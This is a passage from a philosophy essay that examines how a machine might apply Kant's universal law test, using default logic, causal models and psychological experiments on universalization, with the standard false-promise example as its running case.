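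The point about self-interest is harder to accommodate, because it casts doubt on a fact that the theory treats as certain. If everyone made false promises only when it was in their interest, perhaps a fifth of promises would be false. General would then not hold even in the universal-law world, and the machine would permit Karli's maxim. In Kant's wording of the maxim, the borrower promises falsely whenever he believes he is short of money. Sesardić adds "when it is in my interest to do so", since people do not usually try to cheat dangerous criminals. The correction is sensible, but it means the verdict can depend on a clause that Kant left out.

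### When an exception should lift a prohibition

In the last row of the table, Jan holds Karli's watch, which is worth more than the loan. The fact Secured(k) contradicts the justification of Refusal, so ¬Paid(k) no longer follows, and Security yields Paid(k). Jan still does not believe Karli, but she pays. Adding this one fact makes the machine withdraw its prohibition without any change to the rules, which could not happen with strict facts.

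On the practical reading, whether the machine should withdraw the prohibition depends on whether Karli's *act* would achieve her purpose, and here the watch seems to achieve it. If we delete Promises(k) from the facts, Paid(k) still follows. A better machine would run the theory twice, with and without the promise, and count the promise as effective only if the money depends on it. By that standard the false promise is ineffective in the universal-law world, but it is also ineffective in the actual world once Jan has the watch, so universalizing the maxim makes no difference to whether the promise works. The maxim misdescribes how Karli gets her money, so the machine would do better to request a new maxim than to issue a verdict on this one.

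Sesardić's example of courts is harder. Some lenders want a signed promise because they do not trust the borrower and may need to sue. Such a promise helps the borrower get the money, and would do so even in a world of liars. If Karli only wants cash for her trip, there is no contradiction on the practical reading, and I see no reason for the machine to keep a prohibition that rested on lenders refusing to lend. If she wants to have the money *and never give it back*, a working court defeats her purpose. The builder therefore has to record which of these she intends. Kant's borrower knows that he will never be able to repay, and a lender who relies on the courts would want to know this before lending.

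But the machine might learn that Jan believes whatever anyone tells her. A builder might then add a default that gullible lenders believe promises even when lying is widespread, and exempt them from Distrust. Karli then gets her money in the universal-law world, so the test no longer prohibits her promise, just as in the watch case. This time, though, Jan loses the money she lent, and most people would think her gullibility makes Karli's plan worse.

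The two cases are formally alike because in each a new fact blocks a default and the purpose succeeds. The logic doesn't determine that collateral should count in Karli's favor and a victim's gullibility should not. To fix this, a builder could test every maxim against a typical lender and keep facts about the particular victim out of the universal-law world. This would protect Jan from being cheated, but it would also exclude the watch unless Karli made the collateral part of her maxim.

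### Most, thresholds and probabilities

The default theory also doesn't specify how many false promises make false promising "general". Olson's own plan for handling exceptions is to add generalized quantifiers such as "few" and "most". On the usual definition, "most promises are honest" is true if more promises are honest than not. B3 would become "people believe promises to repay only if most such promises are honest", so Otto's lie would no longer matter.

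However, Olson's proof would then fail at step 3. B1 and the universal law together guarantee only one false promise by another person, which does not show that most promises are false. The builder would need facts about numbers, for example that most people who promise to repay a loan want travel money. Even that would not be enough, because the law requires each of them only to make a false promise to *somebody*, and each could also make ten honest promises to other people. The builder would need a further fact to rule this out.

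With those facts in place, the machine could forbid the false promise using only monotonic logic, which is an advantage. But the new B3 still allows no exceptions about who believes promises, so one credulous child in a world of liars would contradict it. We could weaken it again, so that *few* people believe promises unless most promises are honest, but then nothing follows about Jan, who might be one of the few. To conclude that Jan will not believe Karli, the machine has to assume that Jan is typical, which is itself a default. So "most" cannot fully replace defaults, but it could define General, while a default applies the generalization to Jan.

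A builder may also want a threshold other than one half. Sesardić imagines a world in which 20% of promises are deceitful and nobody can tell which. He argues that trusting a promise there is still reasonable, since it has an 80% chance of being honest. Whether a lender should lend on those odds depends on the interest rate. Suppose a fraction p of borrowers repay in full with interest at rate r, and the rest repay nothing. For each dollar lent, the lender gets back p(1 + r) dollars on average, and breaks even when this equals 1. If 80% of borrowers repay, the lender needs 25% interest to break even. At 10% interest, about 91% have to repay. There is no single percentage at which trust in promises ends, so the threshold would have to vary with the kind of loan.

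Thresholds cause a worse problem if the machine uses them to decide which statements to accept. Suppose it accepts any statement with a probability above 90%, and its background knowledge includes the fact that exactly five of a hundred promises are false, but not which five. Each promise has a 95% chance of being honest, so the machine accepts that each one is honest. Together, these statements imply that all hundred are honest, which contradicts the fact that five are not. This problem, known as the lottery paradox, is especially awkward for Kant's test because a machine that forbids maxims when it finds a contradiction would find this one, which has nothing to do with the maxim being tested.

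Defaults avoid this contradiction but do not give a very helpful answer either. If the default is that promises are normally honest, there is one extension for each way of choosing the five liars, which makes more than 75 million. A skeptical reasoner concludes nothing about any particular promise.

The machine could instead use the probabilities without turning them into beliefs. It might estimate that a false promise has an 80% chance of bringing in money now and a 1% chance in the universal-law world. This handles gullible lenders without special exceptions. But a small chance of being believed does not mean that Karli's plan fails. If she could ask a hundred lenders, each with an independent 1% chance of believing her, she would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one who did. Sesardić makes a similar point with the emails in which a supposed African prince offers millions of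 dollars. Nearly everyone ignores so crude a story, and this helps the swindlers because the few who reply are the most gullible.

Probabilities therefore describe the lenders better than defaults do, but they don't yield a contradiction by themselves. They show that Karli's chances would be lower if everyone acted as she does, but someone still has to decide how large a drop should count as defeating her purpose.

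Defaults can also be interpreted as statements about probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* includes logics of extreme probabilities among the main approaches. In such a logic, "lenders normally believe promises" means roughly that the probability of belief, given a promise, is arbitrarily close to 1. This keeps the yes-or-no form of Kant's test, but an 80% rate of honesty would be too low to justify the rule that promises are normally honest. For ordinary lending, I think a builder would do better to treat defaults as working assumptions about a typical lender, and to set the threshold for "general" openly so that others can dispute it.

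## Moral knowledge needed before the test begins

Olson holds that all the background knowledge is non-normative. If so, a machine could reach moral verdicts with the universal law test as its only moral premise. The facts in the published proofs mostly support Olson's view. But somebody has to describe the act before a machine can use any of these facts, and that is harder to do without moral knowledge.

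### An inventory of the facts

Besides the false promise, Olson proves that two maxims are impermissible: murdering the other candidate in order to get a job and hold it securely, and never helping anyone in order to have time for leisure. Singh has proofs about lying and joking. Their proofs assume four kinds of facts.

| Kind | Background fact | Case | Contestable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of a practice | A false promise is a kind of promise. | Promising (Olson) | Hardly |
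| Definition of a practice | To lie is to utter a falsehood knowingly, for a goal that requires someone to believe it. | Lying (Singh) | Yes: some liars do not need belief |
| Definition of a practice | To joke is to utter a falsehood knowingly, for a goal that does not require belief. | Joking (Singh) | Yes: this includes some lies |
| Causal regularity | A promise to repay brings in money only if the hearer believes it. | Promising (Olson) | Yes: collateral or a court may be enough |
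| Causal regularity | People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones. | Promising (Olson) | Yes: untrue wherever people lend |
| Causal regularity | If everyone utters the same falsehood, nobody believes it. | Lying and joking (Singh) | Somewhat: a few may stay credulous |
| Causal regularity | Murdering rivals brings a secure job only if nobody murders you. | Murder (Olson) | Hardly |
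| What agents want | Somebody besides Karli wants travel money. | Promising (Olson) | Hardly |
| What agents want | Somebody else wants to be hired ahead of Karli. | Murder (Olson) | Depends on the job |
| What agents want | Everyone wants time for leisure. | Refusing help (Olson) | Yes: some people do not |
| Human dependence | Nobody lives without another person's help. | Refusing help (Olson) | Yes, for healthy adults |
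| Human dependence | An agent has to be alive to will anything. | Refusing help (Olson) | Hardly |

None of these facts is about what anyone ought to do. Olson's proof works just as well if we replace "murder", which many people define as *wrongful* killing, with "kill", because the proof uses only the fact that a candidate who is killed does not keep the job.

Singh's definitions of lying and joking are more troublesome. Singh describes both as thin, since the first leaves out the liar's intent and the second leaves out humor. Suppose a gang member denies a robbery in court to show his friends that he is loyal, although everyone has seen him on film. He doesn't need anyone to believe him, so by these definitions he is joking, and Singh's theorem about jokes permits the denial. A builder who saw this verdict would want to change the definition, but would probably notice the mistake only because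 perjury seems wrong.

Few people would dispute that somebody besides Karli wants travel money. Olson still calls both this and the assumption about a rival for her job strong, and defends them by pointing out that Karli can never be certain that nobody shares her aims. That shows only that such a person may exist, but the proofs assume that one does.

The proof about refusing help assumes that everyone wants leisure. Under the universal law, people who want leisure help nobody, so nobody helps Karli. Since nobody lives without help, she is not alive. But she has to be alive to will anything, so she wills both that she is alive and that she is not. The proof would fail if even two people didn't care about leisure, because the law would allow them to help each other and Karli.

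Olson argues that people depend on help, citing the adults who feed us as infants and the doctors who treat us when we are sick, and adds that we need such aid sometimes but not always. A healthy adult has already had the help that infants need, so Karli's maxim threatens her survival only if she will need help again. Olson's logic cannot express this condition because it does not distinguish the past from the future.

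The philosopher Barbara Herman thinks Kantians need a whole body of such facts, which she calls a "middle theory", as Wilson explains in *Middle Theory, Inner Freedom, and Moral Health*. It would describe the particular ways human agents are vulnerable, so that people can apply an abstract principle to actual cases. An agent without these vulnerabilities could, without contradiction, will a law of never helping others. A program doesn't need food or medical care, so if it is to test its own maxims, its builders would have to tell it to reason as if it did.

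### Which description of the act?

In 1958, Elizabeth Anscombe called Kant's rule about maxims "useless" unless somebody stipulates which descriptions of an act to use, a charge O'Neill quotes in *Acting on Principle*. Vaccarino Bremner (2022), in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, repeats Anscombe's example of a man who poisons a group of Nazis through their water supply. He is moving his arm, operating the pump, replenishing the water supply and poisoning the inhabitants. All four descriptions are true, but a maxim about moving one's arm will pass tests that a maxim about poisoning people will fail.

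The choice of description matters because different maxims that fit the same act can get different verdicts. O'Neill notes in the chapter *The problem of relevant act descriptions* (2014) that they usually do, since indefinitely many descriptions are true of any act and of any agent.

In Olson's example, Karli might say that she "destroys a collection of cells" instead of saying that she murders Jan. When Olson's procedure writes the universal law, it uses "some" to generalize anything that appears in the act but not in the purpose. The law would therefore be that everyone who wants a job ahead of a rival destroys some collection of cells. People could obey it by pulling up a weed. Nobody has to murder Karli, so there is no contradiction and the machine permits her maxim. Adding the facts that these cells are Jan and that destroying them kills her would not help, because Karli's competitors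 could still obey the law by weeding.

A builder could reject this description without any moral knowledge. Destroying cells does not usually get anyone a job, and it works for Karli only because these cells are her rival. Before running the test, the machine could check whether the kind of act a maxim describes usually achieves the maxim's purpose in the actual world. This check would rule out "destroy a collection of cells" but probably not "kill the only other candidate."

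The features that make an act achieve its purpose are not always the ones that matter morally. In Olson's surgery example, the patient is willing, but an operation will usually save a life with or without consent, so a check on causes gives the machine no reason to include consent in the maxim. Most people think consent matters a great deal. Even if somebody tells the machine to include it, a maxim of operating on people who refuse, in order to save their lives, still seems to pass. To reject that maxim, the machine would need a further fact, perhaps that people stay away from hospitals where surgeons ignore refusals.

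### Tailoring a maxim

An agent can also choose a description *because* it passes the test. Singh considers a man whose maxim is to lie for easy money whenever he is called John Doe. If this became a universal law, only a few people would lie, others would still trust what they hear, and John Doe would get his money. Philosophers call this the tailoring objection.

Banning proper names from maxims would not be enough, because John Doe could call himself a left-handed dentist born on February 29 and get the same result. Timmons, in *Decision Procedures, Moral Criteria, and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions*, notes that some philosophers defend such a ban on purely formal grounds, but he thinks that formal restrictions leave most questions of relevance open.

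Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims for this reason, and also replaces every name with a variable. These changes block John Doe's maxim but not the dentist's, because he can put the detail into his purpose by saying that he wants a left-handed dentist born on February 29 to have travel money. The law then covers only people with that purpose, and on any realistic assumption about trust, their few lies will do no harm. Leaving out circumstances also removes some that matter, such as whether a lender has forgiven a debt.

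A causal check does better here because it lets the machine delete details that don't affect whether the lie works, such as the liar's name or birthday. The machine must still keep any detail that helps the plan, such as the lender's gullibility.

O'Neill originally answered, in a passage Timmons quotes from the 1975 edition of her book, that the test applies to the maxim on which the agent really acts. If John Doe would tell the same lie under another name, his name is not part of his maxim, and writing it down does not make it part of his maxim.

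This answer also works for one of Singh's examples. A man's maxim is that, being a man, he will marry a man because he wants to spend his life with him. Critics object that if all men did this, sexual reproduction would stop. (On the practical reading this would not be a contradiction anyway, since each man could still spend his life with his husband.) Singh replies that the correct maxim is to marry a man when one loves him, and that we must know that people generally marry for love to see this. But we only need to know why *this* man is marrying. He would not marry just any man, even in a society where families arrange most marriages.

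O'Neill's answer is weak because people may be wrong about what they are doing. Olson mentions Oedipus, who in the Greek tragedy marries his mother without knowing who she is. His maxim is about marrying a widowed queen, and nothing seems wrong with that. O'Neill accepts this limit. In a passage Timmons quotes, she writes that Kant's theory shows "how to decide rightly rather than whether actions are right". She later suggested that maxims are fundamental and fairly general intentions, which guide an agent in adopting more specific ones. Timmons objects that it is unclear how general they should be.

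If a machine chooses its acts by a stored rule, its builders can look up the maxim, which makes tailoring easier to detect than it is in people. But the rule can mention only features that the machine represents, so a machine with no concept of consent will leave consent out even if nobody has tailored the maxim.

### Rules of moral salience

Herman thinks that people can use Kant's test only if they have already learned "rules of moral salience", which are rules for identifying the features of a situation that they must notice and include when describing what they are doing. For example, someone with a good upbringing will see that by taking the last seat on a bus she leaves a man on crutches standing, and will include this in her maxim.

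In a passage that Vaccarino Bremner quotes, Herman insists that these rules are "not themselves moral rules". The rules guide how people see a situation, and the test then determines what people may do in it. People acquire the rules through socialization, so the rules depend on culture and could have been different.

To connect the salience rules with Kant's own theory, Herman appeals to what Kant calls the fact of reason, our awareness that the moral law binds us. She thinks this awareness directs our attention to ourselves as moral agents, and then to the conditions that human agency depends on. Vaccarino Bremner objects that Kant argues directly from the fact of reason to the Formula of Universal Law. If "moral law" here simply means that formula, the fact of reason gives the salience rules no support independent of the test.

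In her later work, O'Neill gives salience a smaller role. She says we cannot decide whether to stop some bullying unless we notice it, but noticing is only a preliminary to deciding. Vaccarino Bremner replies that a person who sees the behavior as bullying rather than teasing already has a reason to step in. This seems right. If a program's input includes the word "bullying", somebody has already made much of the moral judgment.

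Vaccarino Bremner discusses a sequence of cases from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy that shows one difficulty builders would face in writing down the salience rules. Causing someone pain is wrong, but not if the pain is a lawful punishment for an offense, unless the court convicted the person unjustly. A rule requiring the machine to mention pain is therefore not enough. The machine also has to mention the punishment and whether the conviction was just, and further facts may reverse the verdict again.

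Dunn (2026), in *On Act-Types and Act-Tokens*, recalls Kant's argument that no rule can govern its own application, because deciding by rule whether a case falls under it would require a second rule, then a third to apply the second, and so on. Kant's example is a doctor who knows medical theory but cannot tell which disease a patient has. Kant concludes that judgment is a talent that people can practice but not learn from instruction. In a program, this regress of rules ends at the input, where a person or another program has already labeled an event as a promise or a threat.

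### The circularity argument

We can now state an argument that moral knowledge cannot all come from the test:

1. The verdict on an act depends on which description of it the maxim contains.
2. The verdict is reliable only if this description is morally adequate, meaning that it includes the features that matter morally and leaves out those that don't.
3. Knowing which features matter morally is moral knowledge.
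4. The test cannot supply this knowledge, because somebody has to describe the act before the test begins.
5. Therefore, anyone who relies on the test with good reason already has some moral knowledge that did not come from it.

The collection of cells supports premise 1, and the patient's consent supports premise 2. For premise 3, Timmons quotes the philosopher R. M. Hare, who grants that we can describe a situation without making moral judgments but says that in choosing the morally relevant features "we are already in the moral business". Dancy makes the point in premise 4 when he says that the categorical imperative rules out maxims we cannot universalize but does not test whether a consideration is morally relevant.

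The reasoning is circular only if someone claims that *all* moral knowledge comes from the test. A lender may know that deception is relevant without knowing whether it is wrong in a particular case, and she could still use the test to find out.

Premise 3 is doubtful where the missing knowledge is about society. To describe a loan properly, we have to know what lenders expect, and to describe a wedding, we have to know why the couple are marrying. Neither is a moral question. Consent and bullying are harder to describe without moral knowledge. A builder could define bullying as repeated, unwelcome treatment of a weaker person, and a program could apply that definition without any moral concepts. However, the builder would have chosen those features because they matter morally. So a machine may contain only social facts and still depend on its builder's moral knowledge.

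A defender of Herman could say that premise 4 overlooks how people who learn salience rules from their culture can later use the test to criticize those rules. Suppose a town teaches its traders to describe overcharging foreigners as "bargaining". A trader could treat this habit as a maxim: when selling to foreigners, I will ignore what they lose, in order to make money from trade. If everyone did this, foreigners would overcharge him when he bought from them, and he might lose more than he gained.

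This works only if the trader already suspects that the habit is wrong and describes it honestly. Vaccarino Bremner thinks that such suspicion comes from what Kant calls reflective judgment, in which we start from a particular case and look for a general concept or principle that fits it. A case that fits none of a person's maxims may lead her to revise them. On this account, people notice such cases through reflection, and the moral law limits which maxims are acceptable. The test can therefore correct what people learned elsewhere, even if they need some moral knowledge before they can use it.

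Timmons looks for the missing knowledge in Kant's second formula, which forbids treating humanity, in oneself or in others, merely as a means. On Timmons's interpretation, an act is right or wrong because of how it affects humanity, and the universal law test is a procedure for finding this out. The relevant features of an act are those that bear on humanity, and Kant's later list of duties names many of them, such as lying, ingratitude and servility. This is a good answer for a defender of Kant, because the moral knowledge would still come from Kant's theory. But anyone building a machine version of the test would have to encode the list, and Olson turned to the test partly to avoid such lists. Olson concedes that the logic may not fully remove the need for human moral intuition.

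Finally, a Kantian can accept the whole argument and deny that it damages the test, which is meant to check maxims, not produce them. O'Neill (1998), in *Universalism in ethics*, argues that principles constrain action without picking out a single thing to do. But even as a check, the test can miss the error in a maxim that misdescribes the act, such as one about destroying a collection of cells, just as a spell-checker misses a wrong word that is spelled correctly.

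Builders could reduce the risk by giving the machine several true descriptions of the same act and having it refer the case to a person whenever the verdicts differ. It would refer the case of the man at the pump, for example, if "operating the pump" passed and "poisoning the inhabitants" did not. This helps only if somebody has thought of the description that matters. Sanwoolu (2025) proposes leaving this to transformer models, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, which he argues can form maxims that take account of morally salient facts. The machine would then depend on what the model had learned in training about which facts are salient.

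## Modelling the world in which everyone adopts the maxim

Once somebody has described the act, a machine has to work out what would happen if everyone acted on the maxim. Suppose the maxim is to borrow money by falsely promising to repay it, and a bank lends on signed promises. The machine must decide whether all the bank's customers lie or only those who need money, whether the bank knows about the lying, and which of today's facts about courts, credit records and past loans still hold. It must also choose a date, because the bank might pay out as usual on the first morning, refuse everybody a year later, and be lending again on some other basis after five years.

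### Rawls's adjusted social world

In John Rawls's version of the procedure, from his lectures on Kant published in 2000, the agent assesses the imagined world after the effects of the change have settled. She adds the universalized maxim to the existing laws of nature and works out what society would then be like. Rawls calls the result an adjusted social world. The agent then checks her maxim for both kinds of contradiction as a member of that world. Rawls assumes that people learn from experience, so a law of false promising would become public knowledge.

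Millgram (2003), in *Does the Categorical Imperative Give Rise to a Contradiction in the Will?*, calls the world in which everyone adopts the maxim the "perturbed social world", another of Rawls's names for it. He describes it as a steady state in which the law is a permanent feature, so nobody there is still reacting to a change. He adds that the procedure is not an algorithm, as Rawls accepts, because nobody can carry out the steps mechanically and be sure of finishing.

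Most accounts of the procedure add that the agent should keep as much of the familiar world as possible, as people do when they ask what would have happened if it had rained. But it is hard to say how far the effects of everyone adopting the maxim should spread. Millgram argues that if people everywhere followed Kant's test, there would be no cars, because cars predictably kill some of their passengers. A driver who wants to know whether she may fill up at the next gas station learns nothing from a world without cars. Millgram therefore distinguishes a highly perturbed world, in which all such effects have occurred, from a minimally perturbed one, in which they fade quickly.

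Waiting for society to settle is also awkward in the case of loans, because the result depends on how long the machine waits. Millgram remarks that we more or less live in the world Kant describes, since people routinely lie to get loans, and that this is why mortgage lenders ask for collateral. If the machine waits only until the bank stops believing promises, a false promise brings in no money. If it waits until the bank has changed its rules, borrowers with property can get loans again, but mainly because of their collateral rather than their promises.

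### From Karli's maxim to a law

Olson gives an exact rule for turning a maxim into a universal law. The rule sorts the names in the maxim into two groups. The agent's own name and any name in the purpose become variables governed by "every". Names that occur only in the act become variables governed by "some". In the maxim of the false promise, "Karli" falls in the first group and "Jan" in the second, so everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody:

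∀a₁ (Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂ Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂)))

In the murder example, Jan's name also occurs in the purpose, since Karli wants to be hired over Jan. Under the law, each person therefore murders *every* rival they want to be hired over, which makes Karli herself a target.

Olson's rule resolves a familiar classroom puzzle, in which the maxim "I will turn up at Times Square tomorrow" seems to fail Kant's test because not everybody would fit. Millgram accepts the failure and concludes that proper names don't belong in maxims. Olson's rule removes them automatically. If Karli goes to Times Square to celebrate the New Year, the law is that everyone who wants to celebrate goes *somewhere*, so people spread out over many places.

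The test does worse with ordinary careers. Suppose Karli becomes a dentist to earn a living. Under the universal law, everyone who wants to earn a living becomes a dentist. Given that dentists cannot earn a living when nobody does anything else, the test forbids her maxim. A maxim of buying clockwork trains and never selling them, which Millgram takes from O'Neill, fails similarly, because nobody can buy trains that nobody sells. Millgram accepts this result too and thinks morality requires the collector to write a more careful maxim, though most people would rather change the test.

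A more serious difficulty is that Olson adds the law to an unchanged set of facts. Suppose those facts include that Otto wants travel money and has never promised anybody anything. Karli's better maxim is to borrow honestly, and its law is that everyone who wants travel money makes an honest promise to somebody. This law contradicts the facts about Otto, and contradictory sentences together imply every sentence. Under the closure rule, an agent wills whatever follows from what she wills, so Karli wills everything and its opposite, and the machine classifies honest borrowing as forbidden. It would also classify brushing her teeth for her health as forbidden if even one person who wants healthy teeth doesn't brush.

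Limiting closure to general facts, which a builder has reason to do anyway, removes the contradiction. But it also leaves the imagined world with no Otto, no bank and no record of earlier loans. The machine needs a way to drop only the facts that conflict with the law.

### What the bank knows

A bank cannot react to lies it has not noticed, so Singh assumes that when a maxim is universalized, everyone believes that everyone else wills it. Singh calls this the heaviest of the three commonsense assumptions behind the murderer example. The formula is more limited. It states that, for any two people, if the first believes that the second believes the maxim's circumstances hold, then the first believes that the second does the act.

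What the bank expects now depends on how Karli words her circumstances. If they are "when I am short of money", the bank can see that each applicant thinks she is short of money, so it expects each of them to lie. If they are "when I am short of money and know that I can never repay", the bank has no such expectation under Singh's formula, because applicants hide this knowledge. The false promise may then succeed for the same reason that Korsgaard thinks a lie to the murderer succeeds. This is awkward for Kant, whose borrower does know that he will never repay. A real bank would notice its losses and conclude that *some* applicants are lying, even if it didn't know which ones, but Singh's formula does not cover such knowledge.

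People also go on believing statements that they have good reason to doubt. Millgram gives the example of airlines, which he says publish schedules they know they cannot keep, while passengers still plan around them and are upset when they miss their connections. He sees two ways for a Kantian to respond. She can treat the loss of trust as an empirical matter and let her moral conclusions depend on what psychologists find. Or she can treat it as a requirement of reason, so that a rational passenger *should* stop believing the schedule. He finds the second more Kantian in spirit. It would also make a machine's task easier, because the machine would not need to know how credulous lenders are. But the machine would then forbid some lies on the ground that they would fail, when in fact they would work.

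### Three ways to change one fact

Logicians and computer scientists have several models of what else changes when one fact does. Three of them suit the universal-law world, and a simple example about a bank is enough to compare them. Suppose that false promising is not general today (not-General), so the bank does not know of any such practice (not-Known). The bank holds no collateral (not-Secured) and pays out on promises (Paid). For simplicity, let two rules be strict. The first is that after a year of general false promising, the bank knows about it. The second is that the bank pays if and only if either it holds collateral or it does not know of general false promising.

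On David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true if B holds in the worlds most similar to ours in which A holds. Usually these worlds match ours until shortly before A, depart from it by some small irregularity, and then follow our laws of nature. In the closest world in which everyone begins to promise falsely tonight, the bank's books are still full of repaid loans tomorrow morning, so the bank lends Karli the money and her maxim passes. A year later, the bank has learned that such promises are false and refuses her. If the law has *always* held, as in Rawls's steady state, there may never have been a bank that lent on promises.

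**An intervention in a causal model.** A causal model, in the form that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, has an equation for each variable that depends on others:

Known := General

Paid := (not Known) or Secured

To intervene, the machine sets General to true, ignores whatever normally determines it, and recalculates only what depends on it. Known becomes true. Nothing makes Secured true, so Paid becomes false, and the maxim is forbidden. These equations do not represent time, so they describe the bank after it has learned of the lying. If the builder adds the equation Secured := Known, meaning a bank demands collateral when it knows about the lying, Paid becomes true again for any borrower who has something to pledge.

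When the machine updates a set of facts, it adds General to its list and changes as few other facts as the rules allow. It has to make Known true. Under the rule about payment, the bank then either holds no collateral and does not pay, or holds collateral and pays. Each outcome requires changing three facts in all, so neither is the smaller change. A skeptical machine therefore concludes nothing about whether Karli gets her money and, if it follows Olson's rule for permission, allows the false promise.

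| Model | Does Karli get the money? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Closest world, if the lying starts tonight | Yes tomorrow, no after a year | Depends on the date |
| Intervention | No | Forbidden |
| Update | Yes in one outcome, no in the other | Permitted by a skeptical machine |

The update goes wrong because its rules have no causal direction. "The bank pays only if it does not know or holds collateral" describes the bank's decision, but the machine also applies the rule backwards and adds collateral to explain a payment. The same kind of error occurs if borrowers are honest today *because* the bank prosecutes fraud. An intervention makes the borrowers dishonest and leaves the prosecutions in place. An update that treats "where the bank prosecutes, false promising is not general" as a rule has to remove the prosecutions, which might have obstructed Karli's plan. A builder can prevent this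 by marking which facts may change in response to which others, but that amounts to adding the causal model.

The closest world differs from the intervention only in its date, and a causal model with separate variables for tonight, next year and the year after would give the same series of answers. Such a model seems the best of the three for a practical contradiction, which concerns what an act *causes*. Olson's own rule for causation requires only that the effect holds whenever somebody does the act, but Olson plans to adapt causal models in future work. An intervention would also handle Otto's case, since it overrides what he does and leaves the bank as it is. Formalisms for action and time address the further problem of what stays the same from one date to the next.

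The builder still has to choose a date and decide which of the bank's reactions to include, and the practical reading gives some guidance. Karli's false promise works tonight only because the bank still trusts borrowers on the strength of past honest ones, so a date before the bank has learned anything hardly tests her maxim as a *law*. Once the bank has started taking collateral, the money no longer depends on her promise. The most informative date is therefore after the bank has begun to learn but before it takes collateral.

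### What people imagine

In the psychology paper *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) propose that when people ask "what if everyone did that?", they imagine everyone *feeling free* to do the act. On this account, becoming a dentist is permissible. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but everyone already feels free to, and few want to.

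On their model, a person compares a world in which nobody acts with one in which all the interested people do. Let U(n) be how well things go when n people act, and let nᵢ be the number who would act if they felt free to. The probability that somebody judges the act acceptable is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β))

where τ measures how strongly the difference affects the judgment and β is a general leaning one way or the other. If things would go much worse with everyone free to act, U(0) − U(nᵢ) is large and P is small.

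To separate this from ordinary concern about consequences, Levine and colleagues used "threshold problems", in which a few people can do something harmlessly but many cannot. In the main story, twenty vacationers fish in a lake when a more powerful hook comes on the market. Fewer than three people can use it without effect, but more than seven will wipe out the fish by the end of the summer. John wants to use it and knows that nobody else will. In one version, the others have no interest in catching more fish. In the other, they would all like to but hold back for the sake of the lake. John's act has the same actual consequences in both versions, but 76% of participants found it acceptable when nobody else was interested and only 44% when everybody was, in a sample of about 600 across this story and four similar ones.

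Participants may have inferred from the others' restraint that there was a norm against the hook. A second experiment, with 250 participants, therefore described all the vacationers as interested in the hook but committed to traditional fishing, and varied only whether heavy use would harm the fish. When it would not, 93% approved of John's using the hook, compared with 51% when it would.

The third experiment matters most for the practical reading. John now runs a tour boat, and a new motor oil would raise both his profits and the fishermen's, but the fish would die if everybody used it. John doesn't need fish, so his plan works just as well under the universal law. In another group of participants who rated the story, 90% said that John would be at least as likely to reach his goal if everyone used the oil. His maxim therefore passes on the practical reading. Participants still objected,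 with 71% finding his act acceptable when the fishermen were uninterested and 42% when they were interested. They seem to have considered what the law would do to everybody on the lake.

This doesn't refute Korsgaard, because she is interpreting Kant rather than predicting what people will say. But a machine meant to match ordinary judgments of this kind will need facts about everyone's welfare as well as the agent's purpose.

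Not everybody reasons this way. When Levine and colleagues showed each participant six versions of the fishing story with different numbers of interested people, 55% approved of John every time and 18% disapproved every time. The remaining 27% changed their answers, and their approval fell mostly where the number of interested people crossed the threshold. These figures exclude half of the 700 people recruited for the experiment, who failed the comprehension questions. Children aged four to eleven heard stories such as one about a boy who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. In the first story they heard, children were more likely to approve if no other child wanted a stone, but 79% of those who heard both versions gave the same answer twice.

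In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had language models share simulated resources, including a fishing lake. The resources lasted significantly longer when the models were told what would happen if everyone took more than a sustainable amount.

A machine could borrow the idea of feeling free, but it would have to know more about people. Olson's law covers whoever *wills* the purpose, and the fishermen who hold back for the sake of the lake have arguably stopped willing to catch more fish. To count them, the machine needs to know what they would do if they saw nothing wrong with the hook. The bank is harder still. If everyone felt free to make false promises, many borrowers would still keep theirs, and the bank might raise its interest rate and carry on lending. Kant's law, under which every needy borrower lies, makes Karli's plan fail. A law under which every needy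 borrower *may* lie possibly does not. (The experiments offer little help here, because false promising is not a threshold problem. Even one costs a lender money.)

### Universalizing the test itself

Millgram applies the universal law test to itself. Someone who follows Kant has roughly this maxim: "When deciding what to do, I will act only on maxims that pass the test, so as to make permissible decisions." Testing this maxim requires working out what the world would be like if everyone acted on it.

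A maxim passes only if it is fit to be a law, and Millgram takes a law to have no exceptions. In the imagined world, then, everyone acts on exceptionless policies, and nobody bends a rule even though people often need others to. In Milan, Millgram wanted to leave a rental car briefly in a lot for permit holders while he carried his bags upstairs, and the guard's refusal upset his plans for the day. An author who finds a serious mistake just before a deadline needs the editor to wait. Millgram argues that such cases are common because people choose their projects without knowing most of other people's policies, and other people set their policies without knowing those projects, so the two seldom fit together by luck.

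The rest of the argument parallels Kant's argument for helping others. If human plans depend on exceptions about as often as they depend on help, nobody can will a world without exceptions, just as nobody can will a world without help. The maxim of following the test therefore produces a contradiction in the will, so the test forbids acting on that maxim.

Korsgaard allows for exceptions by treating a maxim as "provisionally universal". When an unforeseen case turns up, the agent revises the maxim to cover it and applies the new version to all similar cases. Millgram objects first that people change their plans when a rule changes. If the parking lot in Milan admitted anyone who needed a few minutes, drivers would start counting on it, and the next traveler with heavy bags would find it full. The original traveler needed an exception, because a revised rule would have defeated its own purpose.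 Millgram's second objection is that revising is itself a policy and must pass the test. In a world where everyone has always revised their maxims, the maxims are as complicated as a tax code, and people can no longer tell what their own maxims require or whether those maxims could be laws.

In his view, a general clause such as "other things being equal" does not help, because nobody can list the cases it covers or estimate how often they arise, so nobody can tell what the universal-law world would be like. Defaults written into maxims could have the same problem. Rawls leaves room for an "unless" clause in every maxim, but a machine can use one only if it can predict how often people will invoke it. Exceptions in the *background facts* are easier to handle, since they describe what lenders do and nobody has to will them.

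Glasgow (2008) replies in *Is Kantian Ethics Self-Refuting?* that followers of the test need only act on maxims that *could* be laws, and need not treat them as laws. Someone who jogs every Saturday may decide to hike instead, if hiking would also pass. Likewise, the guard can switch from "permit holders only" to "permit holders plus the occasional road-weary traveler" if the new maxim passes. Glasgow concludes that Millgram's argument works only if no maxim containing an exception could be a law. But then the test would produce only absolute rules, and Millgram denies that it does.

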